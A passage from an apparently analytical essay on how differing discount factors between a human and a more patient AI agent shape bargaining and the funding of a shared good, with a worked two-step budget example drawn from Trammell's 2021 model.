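where γ₁ is that party's discount factor and γ₂ the other's. A human at 0.95 who makes the first offer to an agent at 0.99 gets 17%. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, gave experimental subjects different time preferences at random and found that patience does increase bargaining power. But a designer who can simply set γ_A does not need the agent's consent. The model applies only if the agent can hold out, or if it represents someone who is entitled to.

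### Paying for a shared good

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) comes closer to a pure discount mismatch. Two funders with separate budgets pay for the same good, such as medical research. They value their combined spending on it equally and differ only in patience. In the simplest settings, the patient funder spends nothing early on and the impatient one spends nothing later.

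In an example with two steps and no interest, a human with γ_H = 0.5 has $1.2 million and an agent with γ_A = 1 has $0.8 million. The reward at each step is the logarithm of their combined spending. If the human controlled all $2 million, they would spend $1.33 million now and $0.67 million later. The agent would spend $1 million at each step. With separate budgets, the human spends everything now, knowing that the agent will pay for the later step. The agent saves everything because the human already spends more now than the $1 million the agent would choose.

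The resulting split, $1.2 million now and $0.8 million later, is closer to the human's ideal than to the agent's. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage for the less patient funder, because the agent cannot undo spending that has already happened. Measured at γ_H, the human gets about 83% of the gain from controlling the whole budget rather than leaving it all to the agent. If the human controlled $1.33 million or more, they would get exactly the split they wanted. A person who delegates to a more patient agent can therefore avoid much of the loss by keeping part of the budget, as long as the agent cannot access it.

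A human could also require the agent to spend a minimum amount at each step, as some laws do for charitable funds. In the example, making the agent spend $0.13 million now would give the human their ideal split. Trammell finds that acting on someone else's impatience can be extremely costly for a patient funder, and that the relative cost typically grows without limit as that funder's share of the money approaches zero. When almost all the money goes to the present, saving a small sum can make a very large difference later.
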